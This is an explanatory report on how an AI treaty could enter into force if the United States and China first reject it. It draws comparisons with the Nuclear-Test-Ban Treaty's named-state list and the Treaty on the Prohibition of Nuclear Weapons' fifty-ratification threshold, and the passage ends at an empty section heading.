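# Entry-into-force and accession rules for an AI treaty that the United States and China at first reject

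## How treaties become binding, and where the United States and China stand

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Most of its articles contain the states' promises to one another. The last few, called the final clauses, set out which states may join, how they join, and how many must join before the promises bind any of them. These clauses can determine whether a treaty ever takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been open for signature since 1996 but is still not in force, because every state on a specified list must ratify it and several have not. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed ratification by any fifty states, and it is in force even though no nuclear-armed state has joined.

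A treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would raise the same problem acutely. The United States and China ("the superpowers") are home to most of the leading AI developers, and neither government has accepted binding international limits on those developers. Could such a treaty take effect and do anything useful without the superpowers? Could its drafters write it so that the superpowers can join later?

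### From an agreed text to a binding one

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a United Nations treaty, sets out the rules for making treaties. It did not enter into force until January 1980, more than ten years after it was adopted.

Suppose ninety governments meet to negotiate limits on training very large AI models. Their first formal step is adoption, which fixes the wording. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, adoption at an international conference requires two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. If all ninety vote, sixty votes are enough, so the conference could adopt the text even if the United States and China voted against it. Adoption doesn't bind any state to the limits, but under Article 24(4) the provisions on signature, ratification and entry into force apply from that moment, because they are needed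 to determine when enough states have joined for the treaty to take effect.

States next sign the treaty. A treaty can make signature alone binding, but if it requires ratification, a state that has signed can still stay out. Ratification is the formal act by which a state that has signed a treaty accepts it as binding. The word also refers to the approval a government needs at home, which is a separate step. A parliament may vote in favour, but the state has no obligation to other states until its government completes the international act.

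A state that never signed a treaty can join by accession. According to ITCILO's *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions*, accession has the same legal effect as ratification and usually happens after a treaty has entered into force, though the UN Secretary-General has accepted some accessions earlier. Article 15 of the Vienna Convention allows accession only if the treaty permits it, the negotiating states agreed to it in some other way, or all the parties later agree to it. Drafters who hope for a late American or Chinese accession therefore have good reason to include permission in the original treaty, since any existing party might otherwise be able to block the accession.

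The state then deposits its instrument, a signed document recording its consent, with the depositary, the state or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 500 treaties, according to the United Nations' handbook for drafters, *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003). Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state's consent takes effect on deposit. Once enough states have deposited instruments, the treaty normally enters into force after a further thirty days to twelve months, which gives governments time to pass legislation and the depositary time to notify everyone. On entry into force, the treaty starts to bind the states that have consented to it, and they become parties. Until then, the Vienna Convention calls them "contracting States". A state that consents after entry into force becomes a party on the day its consent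 takes effect, unless the treaty sets another date.

Many states sign treaties without ratifying them. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues studied 128 arms control agreements to understand this ratification gap, the share of signatories that never ratify. In their database, 33 states had signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it; current UN records list 25. They found no statistically significant relationship between the gap and more intrusive verification, compliance and dispute mechanisms, or whether an agreement was bilateral or multilateral. If anything, agreements with demanding verification had a slightly smaller gap.

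They suspect domestic politics instead. They rely on earlier literature and individual cases for this, because a null result on design cannot show what the cause is. In the United States a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, which they describe as the highest bar among democracies. In China the obstacles seem to be strategic calculation and bargaining among the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. They did not test entry-into-force clauses, so the finding does not show how much those clauses matter, though it does suggest that no clause will produce the required Senate majority.

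### What signatories and outsiders owe

Signing a treaty has some legal effect even without ratification. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has ratified has the same duty before the treaty enters into force, but only if entry into force is not "unduly delayed". If a treaty cannot enter into force until reluctant powers join, a long delay may therefore end this duty even for states that have ratified.

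The duty is weak. If the hypothetical AI treaty capped the size of training runs, a state that had signed but not ratified would not yet be bound by the cap. One could argue that rushing to start an enormous training run before ratification would defeat the treaty's purpose, but Article 18 doesn't list forbidden acts, and the signatory would surely argue the opposite. The signatory could also withdraw. In April 2019 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from the Arms Trade Treaty, which it had signed but never ratified. Andersson Sundén and colleagues call this "unsigning", and treat signature in general as an easy public signal, with the harder commitment coming later or not at all.

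A state that neither signs nor ratifies a treaty has no obligations under it. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state (a non-party) without its consent. For an obligation, Article 35 also requires that the parties intend to create it and that the third state expressly accept it in writing. Rights are easier to grant, because Article 36 presumes the third state's assent unless there is some indication to the contrary. An AI treaty could therefore give the United States and China a right to receive its reports on dangerous incidents without waiting for either to reply, but it could not require them to send any.

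Article 38 also allows for a treaty rule to bind states that have not joined the treaty if the rule becomes customary law, which forms when states generally follow a practice out of a sense of legal obligation. Such a practice seems unlikely to form on frontier AI while the two states that do most of the development remain outside the treaty.

These rules apply to states, and a company comes under a treaty only through the law of a state that has joined. If Brazil were a party and the United States were not, Brazil could apply the treaty's rules to an American developer's data centre in São Paulo, but the treaty would give Brazil no authority over a training run in Texas.

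### The default rule and its three replacements

Under Article 24(2) of the Vienna Convention, if neither the treaty nor a separate agreement says how the treaty enters into force, it does so once all the negotiating states have consented to be bound by it. A negotiating state is one that took part in drawing up and adopting the text. For the conference of ninety, that could mean ninety ratifications, and any of those states could block the treaty after an election or a change of mind.

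Small groups can live with this. The 1957 treaty founding the European Economic Community needed all six of its signatories. Among treaties deposited with the Secretary-General, however, the rule has never once applied, and the United Nations handbook gives the obvious reason, that universal participation is very difficult to achieve. Drafters replace the default with a clause of their own, usually one of these:

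- A **named-state requirement** lets the treaty take effect only when every state on a list has ratified. The test-ban treaty lists 44.
- A **headcount threshold** asks for a set number of ratifications, whoever they come from. The tobacco control convention of 2003 needed forty, the statute of the International Criminal Court sixty, and a 1956 convention on slavery just two.
- A **weighted threshold** also requires the ratifying states to hold a set share of something. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 parties, including industrialised states with at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions.

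Named lists and weighted shares ensure that the states with the largest stake in the subject, or those without which the treaty could not work, are parties from the day it enters into force. The handbook also warns that such conditions normally delay entry into force. They can create pivotal states, without which the threshold cannot be met, and a pivotal state can hold up everyone else by doing nothing. A headcount avoids this if enough other states are willing to join, but it does not specify which states must do so.

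### The American and Chinese positions in late 2026

In February, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told delegates in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that AI governance must be local because international bodies would bring bureaucracy and centralised control and slow adoption. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that in June Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the administration "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but described ongoing discussions, which had not yet reached a decision, about coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes.

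That same week Trump signed an executive order calling on AI companies to give the government access to their models before public release, so that officials could look for security risks. The order is voluntary on its face, so a treaty that made such testing compulsory would go further. Trump has also argued that efforts to regulate AI would help China.

China's position is harder to read. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that at the White House summit in September, Trump wanted AI kept "exactly where it is", while Xi Jinping spoke of a responsibility to keep its development "always under human control". China also signs AI treaties, at least when it has designed them. On 16 July 2026, it and 28 other countries signed an agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement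 on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026); the United States is not a member. But China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) presents the organization as one that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and works by "extensive consultation". Hosting a forum is a much lighter commitment than accepting limits on one's own developers. When a summit in A Coruña, Spain, produced a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, both China and the United States declined to join it, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

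The United States and China agreed in Beijing in May to open an official dialogue on AI. In September they issued parallel statements announcing its next round and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the wording of those statements; the dialogue's stated purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported no major breakthroughs from that summit.

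Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week later, neither side had explained how this understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The next meeting is due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

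The Vienna Convention covers only written agreements, so an oral agreement is not a treaty under it. Article 3 preserves any legal force an oral agreement may have, but there is no text for a legislature to approve or a third country to accede to.

Some observers see more movement. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* argues that the major powers are starting to agree on catastrophic risks, and cites Bessent's announcement in May of a US–Chinese protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. This is again one official's spoken account. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) quotes the China specialist Samm Sacks, who thinks a formal agreement "may be near impossible" but is unnecessary for now, since the leaders could make political room simply by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries.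 On either view, the two countries could hold useful talks for years without ratifying a treaty.

### Why a treaty cannot simply wait, or simply start

The rest of this report assumes that the United States and China both reject the treaty at first. They may or may not help negotiate it, but neither ratifies or accedes at the start. For the United States, this assumption follows from stated policy, and the Senate's two-thirds rule is a further obstacle to ratification. For China, it is more of a guess. Beijing might well join a treaty it had helped shape, or it might refuse any limits that left American companies free. Either country could join later, because governments change and so do their views of a technology.

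On that assumption, the drafters face a dilemma. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities remain concentrated mainly in the United States and China. If the treaty names them as states that must ratify, either can keep it out of force indefinitely, leaving the willing governments with little beyond Article 18. If it requires only a set number of ratifications from any states, it can enter into force without them, but the training runs that prompted it may continue outside it. A threshold weighted by computing power has the same problem, because a high share would make the two countries' ratification necessary again, while a low one would let the treaty start without covering most of what it was meant to govern.

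Starting the treaty without the United States and China may also lead companies to move to those countries, where its rules would not apply. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that companies, unlike armies, can move to a country with laxer rules. They point to Meta, which withheld a model from the European Union, and to the dozens of firms that asked Brussels in 2025 to delay its AI Act. This evidence is modest, and they say only that strict rules "might" push firms abroad.

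## The test-ban treaty: naming the states that must ratify

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (the test ban) forbids all nuclear explosions, military or civilian. By September 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. That is more than three times the number of ratifications the nuclear ban needed, but the test ban still binds no state because nine states that must ratify it have not done so.

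### Article XIV and Annex 2

Under Article XIV, the test-ban treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run the treaty. The verification system must be working by that day, so the delay allows time to get it ready. Ratifications by other states don't count towards the condition. Tonga's ratification in July 2026, the 179th, therefore brought the treaty no closer to taking effect, though CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) describes it as a milestone for a region that had suffered from nuclear testing.

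*Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history of the negotiations by an analyst who reported on them from Geneva, explains where the number 44 came from. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, started with the members of the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva, as of 18 June 1996. He kept those on the International Atomic Energy Agency's lists of states with nuclear power or research reactors. He also counted only "participating" members. This excluded Yugoslavia, which could not take its seat during its wars. It also excluded Iraq, because the United States did not want Saddam Hussein to be able to hold up the treaty.

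This formula covers a wide range of states, including Bangladesh, Peru and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, each of which had the same power to block the treaty as Russia. Annex 2 names the states, so the list stays as it was in 1996 even if a country builds or closes reactors.

Article XIV also lets a majority of the ratifying states call a conference if the treaty is still not in force three years after it opened for signature. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the conference examines how far states have met the condition for entry into force and decides on measures to speed up ratification. It cannot waive the condition or punish a state for not ratifying. India worried in 1996 that "measures" might mean sanctions, and Ramaker answered on the record that the clause did not refer to Security Council enforcement and left every state free to decide whether to join. Johnson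 reads these assurances as removing any useful ambiguity.

States have held fourteen of these conferences, one every two years since 1999. The *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025), from the latest Conference on Facilitating the Entry into Force of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, urged the missing states to ratify "without further delay". Its measures included a contact list of volunteer countries, regional seminars, and an invitation to the missing states to report any steps they took. Delegates adopted the declaration by acclamation, according to CTBTO's *14th Article XIV Conference calls for renewed action* (2025).

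### How the list got into the treaty

Negotiations began in January 1994. For more than two years delegates paid little attention to the entry-into-force clause, probably, Johnson thinks, because in earlier treaties it had fallen into place at the end. They had plenty of options:

| Proposed by | Condition for entry into force |
|---|---|
| Japan | Any 30 ratifications |
| Sweden | 40 ratifications, including the five recognised nuclear powers |
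| Australia and Indonesia | Any 60 ratifications |
| Russia | 65 ratifications, including every state with nuclear reactors or research programmes |
| Britain, and at first France | Every member of the Conference on Disarmament |
| China | Every member of the Conference, and every state with nuclear power stations or reactors |
| United States | Either 95 per cent of a list, or the five nuclear powers plus a conference that could waive the rest after two years |
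| Australia (later) | A list, which each ratifying state could waive for itself, as in Latin America's nuclear-free-zone treaty |
| Austria | If the treaty was not in force two years after the first ratification, ratifying states could decide to apply it provisionally |
| India (August 1996) | Any 65 ratifications |

The main disagreement was over whether eight particular states all had to ratify before the test ban could take effect. Five of them, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, were the nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The other three, India, Israel and Pakistan, had nuclear capabilities but had not joined that treaty. Russia, Britain and China insisted on all eight. Michael Weston, the British ambassador, argued that requiring only a set number of ratifications would not guarantee that the countries that mattered would join. China, in Johnson's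 account, did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor. Pakistan wanted the treaty to bind India, and Egypt wanted it to bind Israel. The United States would have accepted ratification by the five recognised nuclear powers plus a set number of other states, as The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* also reports.

In March 1996 Britain suggested a formula that covered only the eight. Almost everyone disliked it. Some of the recognised nuclear powers did not want to share their special status, Arab states would accept nothing that seemed to legitimise Israel's arsenal, and India and Israel complained of being singled out. A long list based on reactors included the same eight states without singling them out, but it also gave 36 other states a veto. Three of the nine states whose ratifications are missing today (Egypt, Iran and North Korea) were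 not among the eight.

Ramaker's first full draft, on 28 May, required ratification by the 37 states that were to host certain monitoring facilities. He later said he had meant this as a placeholder. Russia promptly declared the clause final, and China and Pakistan endorsed it.

India objected on two grounds. First, it wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming within a fixed period, which its January proposal set at ten years, because a halt to testing would otherwise freeze the gap between developed and undeveloped arsenals. The nuclear powers would not discuss a timetable. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) reports that the Western ones refused even to strengthen the preamble unless India first promised to sign. Second, India rejected the clause as an attack on its sovereign right to decide whether to join. Ambassador Arundhati Ghose said in July that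 if any countries insisted on naming India, "then those countries did not want the Treaty to enter into force".

The second objection was legally weak, because a state on the list has no duty to ratify, and Ramaker's committee put that on record. But it was strong enough politically for India to withdraw all its stations from the monitoring network on 26 June.

Ramaker had proposed a compromise on 20 June. If the listed states had not all ratified within five years, any 75 ratifications would bring the treaty into force. A ratifying state that objected could defer its own obligations and demand a conference, which would decide by a two-thirds majority. China, Russia, Pakistan and Britain rejected the idea. After President Clinton raised the matter with Prime Minister John Major at a summit in Lyon, Weston received instructions to be more flexible, but they came too late. Ramaker tabled the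 list of 44 on 28 June.

It's unclear whether negotiators had to accept the strict clause to get a treaty. A former American official recalled a memo in which Moscow offered to conclude the test ban among the five nuclear powers alone if the Geneva talks failed. Few if any of the Geneva negotiators knew of it. If the recollection is right, Ramaker may have accepted the clause because of a bluff.

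India then blocked the text in Geneva, where decisions needed consensus. Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. India had probably decided to stay out whatever the clause said, but because it was on the list of states that had to ratify, the treaty could not enter into force without it. Under the clause India itself proposed in August, which required any 65 ratifications, the treaty would have been in force for many years without India.

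### The case for the list

Supporters of the list reasonably argued that a test ban is valuable because it stops the states that would otherwise test. Sixty ratifications could all come from countries that have never had a bomb and have already promised, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, not to build one. A nuclear power that joined them would give up testing while its rivals could continue. If China stopped for ten years while India continued, China could leave the treaty afterwards but could not erase what India had learned from its tests. With a list, no state has to stop testing while a listed rival remains free to test.

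A list can also make it easier to ratify first. When a treaty needs only a set number of ratifications, a cautious government has reason to wait and see what its rival does. Under a list, ratification is a conditional promise to stop when the others stop, so a government can seek its legislature's approval early and at little risk. British officials hoped this would work on Pakistan, which could sign knowing that the treaty would not take effect without India. They thought India would hate to be alone outside the treaty and would eventually join. If every listed state did join, inspectors would have a right of access from the first day in every country likely to test.

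The prediction about Pakistan was wrong. Pakistan voted for the treaty at the UN but announced that it would not sign until its regional situation changed, which diplomats took to mean until India signed. States could also have had the protection that a list offers without giving each listed state a veto over the whole treaty. Some delegations suggested in 1996 that a worried state could make its ratification conditional on a particular rival's. Pakistan could then have waited for India, and Egypt for Israel, while the treaty took effect for everyone else. Nobody turned this into a formal proposal.

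That alternative would give up some leverage over the absent states, and it would not help a government that needed several rivals bound at once. A list of required states is reasonable for two or three close rivals, but it becomes less reasonable with each name that drafters add for diplomatic balance.

### Nine missing ratifications

The listed states ratified quickly at first, and 26 of the 44 had done so by early October 1999. On 13 October the US Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Approval needed 67. Opponents, most of them Republicans, argued that the treaty would make it harder to modernise the American arsenal and that other countries could cheat undetected. No president has brought it back to a vote. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but turned to a different arms treaty. Donald Trump's first administration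 declined to resubmit it, and Joe Biden supported it but did not push for ratification.

Ten more listed states ratified after the Senate vote, ending with Indonesia in February 2012. On 3 November 2023 Russia withdrew the ratification it had deposited in 2000, which cut the number of listed states that had ratified from 36 to 35. Russia said it wanted to "mirror" the American position. The Arms Control Association, a pressure group in Washington, points out that Russia, as a signatory, still has a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The treaty still needs ratification by nine listed states: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, which have signed it, and India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have not.

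Several of these governments are waiting for one another. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *CTBT At Fourteen* (2010) described a chain in which China was very likely to ratify after the United States did. India's leader, Manmohan Singh, had indicated that American ratification would probably prompt India to act, and some observers thought Chinese ratification would help too. Pakistan had said it would sign once India did. This account is sixteen years old, and promises about a hypothetical event are easy to make, but Russia's withdrawal has since added another country to the chain.

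A second group of refusals concerns the Middle East. Bjertén (2025), in *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs*, reports what governments there told the 2025 conference. Israel said that its ratification would depend on the regional situation, and complained that monitoring stations in neighbouring countries were missing or provided no data. Egypt said that it made no sense to demand the test ban's entry into force without also addressing the states that have not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which include Israel. Iran replied to Israel's criticisms by pointing to Israel's warheads. An American ratification might lead states in the first chain to ratify, but it would not settle these disputes.

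### Why 44 ratifications are hard to collect

Even without such links, 44 is a lot of ratifications to require. Suppose that each listed state was 98 per cent likely to ratify and that each decided independently. The probability that all of them would ratify is

0.98^44 ≈ 0.41

or about 41 per cent. At 95 per cent each it drops to about 10 per cent. To give the treaty a 90 per cent chance, each state would need to be about 99.8 per cent likely to ratify.

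The simple product is a good warning about long lists, but it wrongly assumes that states decide independently. When states follow one another, a full set of ratifications is more likely than that product implies. In an invented example of the chain that begins in Washington, the United States has a 20 per cent chance of ratifying over some period. If it ratifies, China has a 90 per cent chance of following. India then has a 50 per cent chance of following China, and Pakistan has a 90 per cent chance of following India. No state ratifies before the one ahead of it. The chance that all four ratify is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 8 per cent. Their individual chances are 20, 18, 9 and 8 per cent, and multiplying those as if they were independent would give about 0.03 per cent.

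The same links mean that one state's refusal can stop every state waiting for it to ratify. Whatever the links, the treaty's chance of entering into force cannot be higher than the least willing state's chance of ratifying. If India has a 5 per cent chance of ratifying, the treaty has at most a 5 per cent chance, however keen the other 43 are. The negotiators in 1996 knew that India intended to refuse, so 98 per cent was never a fair figure for India.

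Each named state's probability of ratifying can also change. Naming a state can make it less willing to ratify, as it seems to have done with India, and gives it bargaining power. A government can also withdraw its ratification while others are still deciding, as Russia did.

### What works without entry into force

In November 1996 the signatories created a Preparatory Commission, based in Vienna, to build the verification system and encourage ratification. It now runs a worldwide network, the International Monitoring System. The stations use seismic sensors, underwater microphones, detectors for very low-frequency sound in the air, and filters that collect radioactive particles and gases. At the end of 2025, 293 of the 321 planned stations and 14 of the 16 laboratories were certified.

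Tibor Tóth, then the Commission's head, noted in his preface to Johnson's book that 20 of the network's stations picked up North Korea's small first test in 2006, when the network was only about 60 per cent complete. Countries that have not ratified the treaty also take part. In 2025 the Commission certified a station in China and renewed the certification of one in the United States.

The Commission adopted a 2026–27 budget with zero nominal growth, so inflation will reduce what it can buy, while many stations are nearing the end of their designed lives. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) describes financial pressure as a threat to the monitoring effort.

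Testing has nearly stopped too. Robert Floyd, the Commission's current head, told the 2025 conference that states had carried out around 2,000 nuclear explosions in the fifty years before the treaty and fewer than a dozen since. Only North Korea has tested this century, most recently in 2017. The decline isn't all due to the treaty. The United States stopped testing in 1992, four years before the treaty existed, and India and Pakistan both tested in 1998. China's halt is stronger evidence of the treaty's influence. China exploded its last device on 29 July 1996, as the negotiations were ending, and announced a moratorium starting the next day.

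### What only entry into force would provide

A moratorium is a policy that a government can change. The interim duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention is not much firmer, because after thirty years a state that has ratified could well argue that entry into force has been "unduly delayed".

The biggest practical loss is on-site inspection. With the treaty in force, inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious event at short notice if at least 30 members of the treaty's Executive Council approved. Until then, the Commission can only rehearse inspections. It planned a large field exercise for Namibia in 2026, the first since 2014.

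In early 2026 the United States alleged that China had carried out a very small nuclear test at Lop Nur, its former test site, in June 2020. China denies it. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) explains that data from the monitoring network and civilian seismic stations are inconclusive, because at such low yields sensors may be unable to tell a nuclear explosion from a chemical one or a small earthquake. A prompt inspection might have shown whether China carried out a test.

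These unresolved accusations put the moratoria at risk. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary quickly denied any such plan, and the United States had carried out no test by late September 2026. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Russia has also threatened to resume testing, and that the UN's disarmament chief has warned that one country's tests could set off others'.

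Provisional application could in theory recover some of what is missing. Austria proposed in 1995 that the states that had ratified could agree to apply the treaty, or parts of it, among themselves, with their own arrangements for verification and funding. The United States replied that this would lack full legal force, so inspections would require the suspected violator's cooperation. Other delegations asked what would happen to a ratifying state that voted against provisional application and lost.

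The proposal failed, but in 2010 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suggested that ratification by all five original nuclear powers could allow the treaty to enter into force provisionally, inspections included. Johnson treats provisional application as a last resort. The American objection still holds, because inspectors could visit Lop Nur only if China had agreed to the arrangement.

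### A clause naming the United States and China

If an AI treaty required ratification by both the United States and China, it could not take effect while they rejected it, and each would have an excuse to wait for the other. Requiring two named states is still much easier to satisfy than requiring 44, as the test-ban treaty does. If two states were each independently 98 per cent likely to ratify, both would ratify about 96 per cent of the time. But neither the United States nor China is anywhere near 98 per cent likely to ratify.

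The best argument for the test ban's list also applies to part of an AI treaty, because neither China nor the United States is likely to accept a cap on training runs that leaves the other's companies alone. A clause that started both caps on the same day would meet this concern. The concern is a good reason to make certain limits depend on both countries, but not to delay the rest of the treaty. Brazil and Japan, for example, could exchange reports of dangerous incidents or agree on common tests for models sold in their own markets without waiting for the United States.

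A long wait would also harm an AI treaty more than it has harmed the test ban. When the test ban opened for signature, all five recognised nuclear powers had stopped testing, and all five signed on the first day. AI developers have not stopped training models, and the United States and China might refuse even to sign. Test-ban monitoring has had to do without access to sites for thirty years, but a seismic station can detect a nuclear explosion from another continent. Checking a training run would probably require access to data centres or to their records.

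Willing states could still set up a preparatory commission to train inspectors and develop tests. They would have to pay for it themselves, and its inspectors could not enter an American or Chinese data centre without permission.

Naming the two countries could even harden their refusal. An American administration that rejects global governance of AI might well see its inclusion on the list as an attempt at coercion, as India did, even though the list would create no duty to join. Drafters who want to name both countries anyway could add a fallback like Ramaker's, under which a set number of ratifications from any states would replace the list after five years. They should include it in the first draft they circulate. Ramaker did not offer his until three weeks after a strict clause had appeared in his own text, and by then the states that liked the strict version would not give it up.

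## The nuclear ban: counting ratifications only

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (the nuclear ban) forbids its parties to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, to host another country's, or to help anyone else do these things. Under Article 15, the treaty takes effect 90 days after any fifty states have deposited their ratifications or accessions. A state that joins later is bound 90 days after its own deposit. No particular state has to join for the treaty to take effect, so none has a veto. Each ratification or accession counts equally, and the clause sets no deadline.

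### From adoption to the fiftieth ratification

A UN conference adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1, and it opened for signature that September. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) lists the date on which each state joined. Guyana, the Holy See and Thailand ratified on the day signature opened. The total reached 19 by the end of 2018 and 34 a year later. Ireland, Nigeria and Niue all joined on 6 August 2020, the 75th anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Under Article 15, Niue, with fewer than 2,000 people, counts the same as Nigeria, with more than 200 million. Honduras deposited the fiftieth ratification on 24 October 2020, and the treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021, about 42 months after its adoption.

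By November 2026, 101 of the 197 states that could join had signed or become parties, and 75 of them were parties, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states has signed. The countries under American nuclear protection, namely the NATO members, South Korea, Australia and Japan, have not signed either, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026).

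### Why any fifty states would do

NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* traces the treaty to the Humanitarian Initiative, a group of states without nuclear weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations, so a clause that only counted ratifications was close to the only kind that could work. A clause that required those nine states to ratify would have let governments that opposed the treaty block it, and by 2017 a clause of that kind had kept the test ban from entering into force for more than twenty years.

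Counting only ratifications also suited the drafters' aim. They wanted many states to declare nuclear weapons illegal, hoping this would make the weapons harder to defend politically. Unlike a test ban, such a declaration can be useful even before the states it is aimed at join.

Requiring only fifty ratifications brought the treaty into force much earlier than a somewhat higher threshold would have. With a threshold of sixty, like that of the statute of the International Criminal Court, it would have entered into force in June 2022. With a threshold of 75, it would have done so only in 2026, and with 80 it would still not be in force. These dates assume that every state would have joined on the same day regardless of the threshold. This assumption probably understates the delay, because several states joined in June 2022, around the time of the parties' first meeting, which could not have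 taken place before the treaty was in force.

### What entry into force started

Within 30 days of becoming bound, each party must tell the UN Secretary-General whether it has owned nuclear weapons, still owns any, or hosts another state's. A party without a comprehensive safeguards agreement must begin negotiating one within 180 days and bring it into force within 18 months. These agreements let international inspectors check that a country's nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Parties must also punish prohibited activities under their own criminal law, help victims of nuclear use and testing in their jurisdiction, and clean up contaminated land. Article 12 requires them to encourage other states to join.

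Article 8 required the parties to meet within a year and then every two years, with a review conference after five years and every six years after that. The pandemic delayed the first meeting, in Vienna, until June 2022. Two more followed in New York, in late 2023 and March 2025. Between meetings, an informal working group works on helping victims and cleaning up test sites. Kazakhstan and Kiribati, where other countries once tested their weapons, co-chair the group.

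All this could happen without a nuclear-armed state. None has joined, so Article 4, which sets out how such a state would disarm after joining, has never applied to anyone.

The treaty also invites non-parties to attend meetings as observers, and Article 9 requires those that attend to share the cost. Some American allies attended the first two meetings, but none of the 31 allied states that oppose the treaty at the UN attended the third. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, an annual survey by the charity Norwegian People's Aid, links their absence to the tense security situation in Europe. The survey measures progress against the treaty and advocates that every state join, so its findings that are unfavorable to the treaty deserve particular weight.

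### The first Review Conference

The first Review Conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa presiding. Delegates adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). The most concrete result was an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing. But delegates did not settle how to pay for this help over the longer term and postponed setting up a trust fund.

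nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026) carries a summary by Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. Parke describes the mechanism as voluntary, and also mentions a work plan for attracting more signatures and ratifications. Perera (2026), in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026*, adds some details. A committee will continue work on the trust fund, and the UN's disarmament office will run a database that matches requests for help with offers. The parties also made their advisory group of fifteen scientists permanent. They will next meet in late 2028, with Indonesia in the chair.

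Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the parties' declaration rejected what they called "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies". The parties urged all non-parties to join and promised to talk to them in the meantime. They also called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), though those states have no obligation to respond.

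Six months earlier, the 191 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the five recognised nuclear powers, had failed to agree at their own review conference. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) records that the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, put forward four versions of an outcome document. The nuclear ban's parties reached consensus more easily at least partly because none of them had nuclear weapons to give up. Starting without the main powers can help a treaty run smoothly, but it also leaves the treaty with little influence over them.

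### What the treaty has changed

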